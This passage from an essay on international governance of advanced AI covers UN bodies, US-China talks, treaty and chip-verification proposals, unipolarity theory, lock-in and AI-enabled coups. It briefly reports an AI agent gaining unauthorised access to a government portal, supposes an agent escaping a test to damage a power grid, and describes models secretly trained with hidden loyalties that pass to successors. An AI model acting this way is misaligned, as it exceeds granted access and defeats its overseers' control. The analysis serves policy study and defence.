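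A legally binding treaty can still fail to restrain its members. No court can force a nuclear-armed state to obey, and many arms control treaties let members withdraw with a few months' notice. Powerful states mostly comply with such treaties when they would lose more than they gained by breaking them, for instance because the other side would then break them too.

### What the UN and the summits have produced

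In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every government, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's proposed members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

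The panel could help a country like Malawi, whose government would otherwise learn about frontier models mainly from the companies selling them. But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory. METR needed internal data to measure the acceleration at Anthropic, so a panel that read only published results could easily miss the next acceleration.

In February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi. It supports voluntary schemes to spread computing and other AI resources more widely. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained no obligations.

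The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) contains obligations, but it excludes national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those are the uses of AGI that other countries have most reason to fear. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but isn't bound by its terms unless it ratifies.

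### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent body that will promote cooperation and global governance, and names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a news agency report (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

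WAICO's main attraction is a share of the gains from AI. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Chinese officials promise to focus on practical projects and training in the Global South. None of WAICO's published aims limits the AI that China may build.

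Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO gives its members a seat, but the United States isn't a member, so they can't use it to vote on what American companies do. It could still help them bargain if it made China a more credible alternative supplier. That would depend on whether China shared model weights or only provided access to its own servers, since it could withdraw that access.

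### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The first round took place in September as part of wider trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

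*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September statements from both governments, which are almost identical in wording. The White House writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where Beijing writes "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual name. Both terms here mean AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence.

The accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, match less well.

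| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Agreed, to exchange views on "risks and benefits" | Agreed, in the same words |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (November) | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
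| Testing models before release (November) | The Treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange methods | No mention in the account of the summit |

The American account of the military agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only the launch of a major operation. Under the narrower version, a general who approved the start of a campaign could let AI pick every target after that. In China's official account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for human control, but the reported agreement is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

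Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). President Biden and Xi set a clearer precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their summaries.

The incident channel may be the most useful result of the U.S.-China AI talks. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it wasn't under attack. But public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

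None of this slows the development of AI. In a speech before the summit, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to manage risks while the two countries went on competing (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Washington tightened its chip controls on China three days before the leaders met, and Trump rejected global regulation on the day of the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

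| Arrangement | Does it restrain the leading states? | Do others get information or a vote? | Do others get a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | No | Information and a place in the discussion | No |
| New Delhi declaration | No | Only through voluntary cooperation | Only through voluntary schemes |
| Council of Europe convention | A little, outside defence and security | Members can take part in its meetings | No |
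| WAICO | No | A seat for members | Promised, but the amount is unclear |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Perhaps in a crisis | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Perhaps, if both sides mean the same thing | No | No |

### Proposals for stronger limits

A framework convention sets out broad aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024. It would commit states to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make decisions about its future in a way most countries could accept as legitimate. Smaller groups of states could write urgent protocols without waiting for the rest.

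In principle, the CIGI plan would give other countries all three things. But it would not restrain anyone until states agreed on a protocol that set limits. The UN climate convention of 1992 followed the same model. Its first protocol with binding emissions targets was adopted five years later, in Kyoto, and the United States never ratified it. If AGI arrives within a few years, a similar delay would mean that the limits came too late to prevent a monopoly.

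The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build, but people could keep using existing models.

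This treaty would restrain the leading states far more than any agreement now in force, and would probably prevent a monopoly on AGI while it held. It would also restrain everyone else. A middle power that joined would give up any chance of catching up, and the United States and China would make the main decisions by consensus. Other countries would be safer from a dangerous race, but the treaty isn't mainly a plan for sharing wealth.

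In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is a more modest request than a treaty but could be a step towards one.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes American legislation that would require companies to assess risks and accept outside testers, and would let the government block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

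A law like this would bind American companies more firmly than a treaty, because courts could enforce it. It wouldn't bind the American government, which could repeal the law or exempt a military project. Foreigners would have no vote on it, though they might benefit from a slower and more closely supervised leader. If Chinese companies didn't wait as well, the wait would use up most of an American lead of about 93 days, which gives Washington a reason to want Beijing's agreement. Amodei's earlier essay in September also called for cooperation with China, while arguing that China must not become the dominant AI power.

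### How inspectors could check

A limit on training is easier to enforce than a limit on ideas because large training runs need many chips. Verification would probably combine three methods.

**Counting chips.** Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could register a number for each chip as it left the factory, then check randomly chosen chips to confirm they were where their owners said. Chips already sold would be harder to trace.

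The count would have to be very accurate. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a hidden cluster would reach MIRI's two thresholds in the following times.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

If a country had ten million such chips and hid one in a thousand, it could exceed the upper limit in three days. The hidden chips would need about ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small amount of cheating wouldn't immediately produce a frontier model by today's standards.

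Inspectors could use satellite images to find the largest data centres by their power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs only about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes and could pass for a factory, so inspectors would also need tips from intelligence agencies and the right to visit suspicious buildings. Inside, they could count the chips and check how those chips are connected. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange data very quickly, so slower connections between groups of chips would make training difficult but still let companies use the chips to answer customers' questions.

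Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes monitoring training runs by having chips regularly record parts of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a full account of the training, and the inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen steps to check whether the results matched. If a developer had falsified 5% of the steps and inspectors reran 60, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false step (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspectors would need a secure place to do this, since a developer wouldn't want a rival's inspectors to take its weights.

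Newer methods make limits on training compute harder to maintain. Reasoning models learn partly by producing huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for the same result. If they cut it to a third each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴. The limit would have to keep falling, or members would have to restrict research, as MIRI proposes. Research restrictions would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what researchers are working on.

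The United States and China would both have to take part. By Segal's figures for 2025, they together had about 90% of the computing power of the world's AI clusters. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would also have to help, because they make the chips, memory or chipmaking equipment. Beijing would object to Taiwan joining as a state, so inspectors might need an arrangement with Taiwanese chip companies instead. Countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, would need to admit inspectors too, or developers could move there.

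Each side would also learn from inspections where the other's chips were. That would help a rival plan the kind of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on, so both governments may be reluctant to agree.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, but a less ambitious agreement succeeded two decades later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognised the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they received a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

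| Promise | How well states kept it |
|---|---|
| Most states won't build nuclear weapons | Mostly kept. Nine states have them today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Inspectors will check | Partly kept. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991, and inspectors later gained wider powers |
| Members will share peaceful technology | Partly kept. About 30 countries have nuclear power, but suppliers restrict the most sensitive equipment |
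| Nuclear states will negotiate disarmament | Poorly kept. Warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but no recognised nuclear state has disarmed |

The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons was the best kept of those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the treaty was not the only reason. Germany and Japan also had American protection, and nuclear weapons are expensive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

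Sharing technology sometimes undermined the rest of the bargain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers then tightened their export rules, which annoyed countries that had joined partly to get the technology. In 2008 the same suppliers made an exception for India, although it had never signed the treaty.

Most of the cuts in warheads came from the end of the Cold War and from separate deals between Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal. States without nuclear weapons had one good chance to press for further cuts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was due to last 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely in return for further political promises, and could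 no longer threaten to let it expire.

An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would have the same weakness if most countries gave up frontier development at once and the leaders promised to share control later. Inspectors would also be unable to separate the peaceful and military uses of an AGI, a problem the NPT mostly avoided. Fuel for an ordinary power station needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, so inspectors can tell it from weapons material. Without a similar way to check how an AGI is used, the leading states could refuse to share it on safety grounds, and they might be right.

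### A deal between two powers

The NPT also shows that rivals can cooperate to keep other countries from acquiring a technology they already have. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of its text together during the Cold War. The United States and China might similarly find it convenient to slow their own AGI race while keeping other countries out of it.

An agreement between the two powers could make other countries much safer, even those with no vote on it, because a war between the two or an AI that escaped control could harm everyone. But those countries might lose their best alternatives. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Xi told Trump in September that their countries should guard together against the misuse of AI. If the two governments decided that publishing powerful weights was too dangerous, Malawi's health ministry would lose its protection against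 a cut-off. And if they agreed on which countries could buy frontier models, a buyer that one of them refused could no longer turn to the other.

American chip controls already extend to other countries. The restrictions Washington announced just before Shenzhen cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, whose owners may lose customers because of a dispute their own governments had no part in.

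Countries outside an agreement could also miss information about incidents that affect them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The September agreement would give the United States a channel for telling China about an incident like this, but it creates no such channel for Australia.

Outsiders also have little control over how long a bilateral deal lasts. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles, many of which threatened Europe. The United States accused Russia of cheating and left the treaty in 2019. European governments had depended on it for three decades but had no vote on whether it continued.

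The countries that supply chips and equipment are in the best position to demand more. They could refuse to admit inspectors to their factories unless they received the inspection results, a vote on changes to the limits, and regular opportunities to renew or leave the agreement. They could also ask that every government receive incident alerts. Brazil and Malawi have no such factories, so they would depend on the suppliers to bargain for them too, or on the two powers wanting their cooperation for another reason.

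## Would a world led by one AI power be stable?

If no treaty restrains the leading states, one of them may pull so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. When people argue about whether such a world would be stable, they are often asking different questions. Some ask whether the leader could reach that position without a war, while others ask how long its dominance would last or whether lasting dominance would be good for everyone else. The answers may differ, since a country could gain dominance through war and then keep the peace for centuries, and its rule could be cruel even if it were peaceful and impossible to overthrow.

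### Why a rival might attack early

Suppose the leader in AGI and a rival are competing for territory, resources and influence worth 100 in total. If they fight now, the rival has a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 15 in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 25 to the rival (40 − 15) and 45 to the leader (60 − 15). Once the leader has turned AGI into weapons, the rival's chance of winning drops to 5%. Fighting would then be worth −10 to the rival (5 − 15), so the leader could take nearly everything without a war. A rival that waits can therefore expect about 0, compared with 25 if it fights now.

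Both sides would do better with a permanent deal that gave the rival 30 instead of 25 and the leader 70 instead of 45. But once the leader's weapons were ready, nothing would stop it from taking the 30 back. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how it can lead to war even when both sides can see a deal they would prefer.

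Whether the rival waits or fights depends on how much it trusts the leader. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, waiting for a promised 30 is better than fighting only if the leader is more than 83% likely to keep its word (25/30). A promise of 55, the most the leader could offer before it would prefer war, lowers that threshold to about 45%. However, a leader that planned to cheat could promise 55 as easily as 30, so a bigger promise might not reassure the rival.

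Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If the harm to the rival from a war would be 60, fighting now is worth −20, so waiting is better even if it is worth 0. But if the rival's government expects the leader to destroy or subjugate it, waiting might be worth −50, and an attack could look like the less bad option.

The rival leaders' beliefs about AGI therefore matter as much as its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses this gap between perception and reality. If a rival's leaders thought a disarming first strike was months away, war might follow even if such a strike were technically impossible. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, points out that government advisers who tell officials AI will change the world may make war more likely, but that keeping officials uninformed hardly seems wise either. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),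 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming, lasting advantage for the winner is dangerous for the United States too.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for when states might be tempted to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might add to the pressure to act, or it might deter leaders from a huge gamble against a danger whose size and timing they don't know. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that preventive war has the same problem as sabotage threats, which is that nobody would know when to act. A country that simply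 outgrew the others would offer even fewer obvious moments to attack.

The American nuclear monopoly gives some reason for hope, because the United States expected to lose it and still didn't attack the Soviet Union. The commitment problem makes war more likely, but not necessarily the most likely outcome.

### Could benefits and guarantees remove the reason to attack?

Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects: protecting the facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and rewarding restraint. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy relies mainly on protection, making the AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. Hardening data centres takes time, though, and a rival might attack before the work is finished, while it still has a chance of succeeding. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which may be hard after a hack or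 an assassination.

Rewards make waiting more attractive. In the example, suppose the leader hands over benefits worth 10 that it can't take back and promises another 20 later. The rival then needs 75% confidence in the promise to prefer waiting, instead of 83%. If the leader handed over more than 25 at the start, the rival wouldn't need to trust it at all.

It is hard for the leader to offer rivals benefits that would keep their value if it, as a far stronger state, turned hostile. The leader can't take back a vaccine someone has already received, but it could freeze a fund or seize a factory. The safest reward for a rival would be its own copy of the AGI and enough chips to run it, but that would end the monopoly.

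Guarantees have a similar drawback, since the leader might bypass foreign kill switches or replace military AI built to respect other states' sovereignty. Nuclear submarines that the leader can't find are better protection because they don't depend on its goodwill, but a leader that has to fear them isn't completely dominant.

A country that wanted only to be the richest and strongest in the world could accept such limits, and it might well be able to reassure its rivals. But any guarantee worth having would be unacceptable to a country that wanted complete control, because it would deny the country that control. The approach to dominance is therefore most dangerous if a nuclear-armed rival believes that the leader wants complete control and is about to get it.

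Most countries could not realistically attack the leader. This makes war with them less likely, but it also means the leader doesn't need to offer them anything to prevent one.

### Does a large lead discourage challengers?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many scholars expected unipolarity, a system with only one great power, to be brief. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it was durable and peaceful. He reasoned that the American lead was so large that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States. Weaker states would therefore side with it instead of forming a bloc against it, and the United States would have the means and the motive to calm disputes among them. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this order was that Americans would lose interest in running it.

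Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that unipolarity rules out wars between great powers, since there is only one. But he thinks it encourages other wars. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other for help, and the danger of a clash between them restrained both. With a single great power, the small country has no protector. It can't be sure of the great power's intentions, so it may arm itself, and the great power may attack to stop it. If the great power withdraws from world affairs, other nuclear-armed states may fight one another.

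As evidence, Monteiro counts the years in which great powers were at war. The last column of the table uses the same data but divides by calendar years.

| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years spent at war | Average number of great powers at war each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 1.1 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 0.3 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 0.6 |

The share for 1990–2011 is high largely because it covers a single country, which was at war in 13 of the 22 years. Measured by the number of great powers at war in an average year, the Cold War was the most peaceful period, followed by the unipolar period after 1990 and then the period before 1945.

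Wohlforth (2012) calls Monteiro's measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He writes that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or the chance that any given state is at war. He also notes that well over 90% of the casualties and costs of America's wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, which a theory about relations between states doesn't easily explain. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, adds that Monteiro overlooks how domestic politics helps decide whom the leading state attacks.

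But Wohlforth accepts two of Monteiro's criticisms of his original theory. It said little about small states, and it couldn't explain peace among the other major powers without assuming that the United States chose to stay involved.

Both can be right because they largely measure different things. A world with one dominant power can have few wars overall and still be dangerous for a weak country that the leader dislikes. In Monteiro's terms, even Japan and Germany are "minor powers" because neither could deter the United States alone.

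Scholars also disagree about whether American unipolarity lasted. Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that no state was likely to match the United States for many decades. A Cato Institute essay responding to a later version of the argument claims that other states are already balancing against the United States, and that this shows the system is no longer unipolar, even with an American defence budget approaching $1 trillion.

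### If machines replace soldiers and officials

All of these theories describe states that need people to fight for them and carry out their orders. AGI would weaken some of the theories' premises and strengthen others.

Wohlforth's claim that a big lead discourages challengers looks stronger with an AGI monopoly. China closed part of the gap with the United States over several decades because its economy grew faster. It would have much less hope of doing so if American AI designed better weapons every month and American robots built them. The leader would also have less reason to withdraw from the world if its patrols cost little money and led to few deaths.

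Monteiro expects frequent wars to exhaust a dominant power and turn its public against the fighting, so that it may eventually withdraw. The United States left Afghanistan after 20 years, although the Taliban had far weaker weapons. An army of machines would remove much of this pressure to stop a war, and perhaps some of the reluctance to start one. Machines might also be much better at controlling an occupied city, because they could watch every street without getting tired. The early years of an AGI monopoly could therefore bring more attacks on weak states, though the attacks might end later because no weak state would still try to resist.

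Monteiro's theory assumes that the leader is too weak to control how every other state behaves abroad, so it no longer applies once the leader gains that control. Monteiro calls such a leader a hegemon and the system a hierarchy.

In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that unipolarity can last if war between major powers would be extremely destructive, as nuclear weapons make it, and if the leader lets other powers keep growing economically. A country with nuclear weapons and a growing economy can then feel secure without challenging the leader. An AGI monopoly could undermine both conditions. Better sensors and missile defences might make rivals doubt their nuclear deterrents, and a leader trying to outgrow the world would stop others from catching up. On Monteiro's theory, rivals should respond by arming themselves. Whether that ended the leader's dominance would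 depend on whether they could still build anything that threatened it.

The two conditions are most useful for the period before the lead becomes overwhelming. A leader that wants to rise without conflict should avoid threatening its rivals' deterrents or their growth, but it would have to threaten both to become completely dominant.

### How AI could make an order permanent

No human government has lasted more than a few thousand years. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials disobey, and rebels or foreign armies sometimes win. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. They think the result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that stays very hard to change for millions or even trillions of years. They argue only that this would be technically possible,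 not that anyone will do it.

Their argument has three parts:

1. An institution could preserve a detailed record of its goals almost perfectly. The record might be a constitution, an AI trained on it, or even a computer emulation of the founder's brain that later AIs could consult.
2. AI systems could pursue those goals without ageing or changing their minds. The institution could keep many copies, have them check one another, and restore any copy whose values had drifted.
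3. If the institution already held most of the world's economic and military power, these systems could defend it from rebels and rivals.

The first part relies on error correction, which computers already use. Suppose five machines each hold a copy of a constitution, and each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. At the end of the year, the majority version replaces any copies that differ. The constitution is in danger only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. With eleven copies, it is about one in two billion.

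Those figures assume that the copies fail independently. If all the copies shared a flaw with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of ruining them all, the constitution would last about 1,000 years on average, however many copies there were. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, the whole institution needs an annual risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million, and nobody has experience building anything that reliable.

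The argument also assumes that people know how to make AGI follow the goals they give it. If they don't, the AGI might pursue other goals, perhaps just as permanently. Another assumption is that no outside force, such as a natural disaster or a more advanced alien civilisation, can destroy the institution.

Even a faithful AI would have to interpret its instructions in situations the founders never imagined. A constitution from 2035 might forbid "foreign interference" without making clear whether that covered a colony on Mars whose people had edited their own brains. Consulting a copy of the founder would settle such cases, but the copy might change his mind, especially after hearing good arguments. The institution could stop the copy from learning anything new, but then somebody increasingly ignorant would be deciding the cases.

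Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he considers lock-in one of the argument's weakest points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. The 2022 report, co-written by a physicist whose informal notes Karnofsky had cited, supplies much of that detail. It makes a strong case that AI could remove the ordinary reasons why regimes end. The claim that an order could last millions of years is much less secure, because it requires every unforeseen cause of failure to be extremely rare. But even an order that lasted only 500 years would outlast everyone alive at its start.

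### Would a winning coalition hold together?

The dominant power might be a group of countries, and its members could turn on each other. In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If a bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow everyone else, 51 of them can join together and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25.

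If the exclusions continued, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2, where it would stop because neither of the last two would have a majority. Somebody who joined the original 51 would probably end up among the losers. If chance decided who stayed in, each of the 100 would have a 2% chance of getting half the world's output and a 98% chance of getting almost none. The average share would be 1%, the same as at the start. People who foresaw this might agree not to exclude anyone.

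Foresight might not protect all 100, however. Suppose each person refuses to join any group that could later exclude them. A group of two is safe, but a group of three isn't, because two can exclude the third. A group of four is safe because excluding anyone would take a majority of three, and one of those three would be the next to go. By the same reasoning, the safe sizes up to 100 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A cautious person wouldn't join a group of 51, because 32 of its members could exclude the other 19. But 64 people could exclude the other 36 without risking exclusion themselves. Real countries differ in size and can't calculate this precisely, but the example suggests that fear of betrayal could produce a larger winning coalition without protecting the countries outside it.

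Davidson gives four reasons why the objection might fail:

- **Risk-taking.** Coalition members might go ahead despite the danger, as people who stage coups do.
- **Ideology.** A shared cause such as democracy might unite them, with no similar cause to unite a smaller faction later.
- **Credible commitments.** They might use AI to bind themselves never to split.
- **Government power.** If the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

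He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. Ideology may be less reliable than he suggests, as America's allies learned from the McMahon Act and the June 2026 ban. AI-backed commitments would last only until someone managed to rewrite the AI.

A government could probably stop half of its own economy from breaking away. But that protects the rest of the population only if the government answers to them, and a small group might take control of the government itself.

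### A coup inside the leading state

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey the plotters, officials have to keep working, and enough of the public has to stay at home. If AI did the work of the soldiers and officials, the plotters would need to control the AI instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize a country. It identifies three main dangers.

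A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems openly built to obey the head of state personally. These systems would carry out illegal orders that a human officer might refuse.

**Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to behave normally. If the armed forces adopted the model, they might not discover its loyalty until it was too late. A model that helped build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

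A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while anyone who might stop them would have only older systems.

A national AGI monopoly would make all three more dangerous. If there were several comparable AI powers, a foreign government could expose a coup, shelter its opponents or refuse to trade with the new regime. Under a monopoly, the new rulers would inherit a lead over the whole world. Citizens of the leading state would then have no more say than the Valdians in our earlier example, and possibly less protection, since the regime's police could reach them directly.

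The report recommends that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including their own developers and the head of state. Outside experts should check models for hidden loyalties, and several branches of government should have access to the best AI. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one developer, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models would not affect every weapon. These measures seem sensible, and most are small burdens compared with what they protect. But they need to be in place before the armed forces rely on AI, because a government that already has a loyal robot army can ignore them.

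A coup might not shorten the country's dominance. A new ruler who controlled the AI could lock in the regime just as an elected government could. An internal collapse that freed other countries would require a civil war or rival factions with comparable AI, which could be extremely destructive.

### One leader or several?

Even if the leader's dominance were peaceful and lasting, it would be debatable whether several countries should stay powerful. Forethought's plan for middle powers ends with arguments on both sides, and its author notes his own bias as a British resident.

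The main arguments for a single leader are about safety. Rival powers may go to war. They may also race to develop a dangerous technology, or hand over more and more decisions to AI that nobody fully controls, because any country that hesitates falls behind. And some weapons favour the attacker so heavily that everyone is in danger if even one government, or one group under its protection, builds them. Fearon thinks the spread of such weapons to small groups is a greater danger from AGI than a war between great powers. A single leader could enforce the same controls on every laboratory.

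The main argument for having several powers is that if one country, such as the United States, dominated the world and its political system failed, everyone would be affected. Several powers could also try different ways of governing a society with AGI, and people could compare the results. The middle powers include many democracies, some of which look more robust than America's. They would have reason to support democracy and competition in the United States, since they would want a reliable ally and several companies to buy from. They might also press the leading states to slow down reckless AI development. When several powers bargained over space or a new weapon, each would have to justify its demands to the others, which may favour fairer principles.

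Whether extra powers make the world safer depends on how many of them have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose each power has an independent 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. The chance that the whole world falls under tyranny is 10% with one power but 0.001% with five, because all five would have to become tyrannies. Now suppose each power has an independent 5% chance of letting somebody release a pathogen that kills most of humanity. That risk is 5% with one power but about 23% with five, because a single failure is enough.

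These chances aren't fixed. Five powers might become tyrannical for the same reasons, and one tyranny might conquer the other four. A single leader might also be more careless than five that watched each other, or it might create a pathogen itself. Still, the comparison suggests that a single leader is preferable if the main fear is engineered pandemics, and several if it is tyranny.

Several powers could get some of the safety benefits of a single leader if they agreed to police the most dangerous technologies together and stayed independent in everything else. Each would have to accept inspections, and verification and enforcement would be difficult. But the agreement would need to cover only a few technologies, and a tyranny in one country would not automatically take over the others.

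An order can be stable without being just. Valdia might enjoy 500 years of peace while its people remained dependent on a foreign licence. Stability makes a cruel regime worse, because its victims can no longer expect it to weaken or its ruler to die. A just order that can't defend itself may not last long enough to help anybody.

We also know far less about what a good long-term future would be than about some of the ways to prevent one. A government in 1800 that had locked in its values might have preserved slavery forever. This is a reason to make only a few rules very hard to change, such as bans on engineered pandemics and on seizing power by force, and to leave later generations free to revise the rest. The technology that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could protect those few rules as effectively as a dictator's wishes, and whoever controlled the AI at the time would decide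 which it protected.
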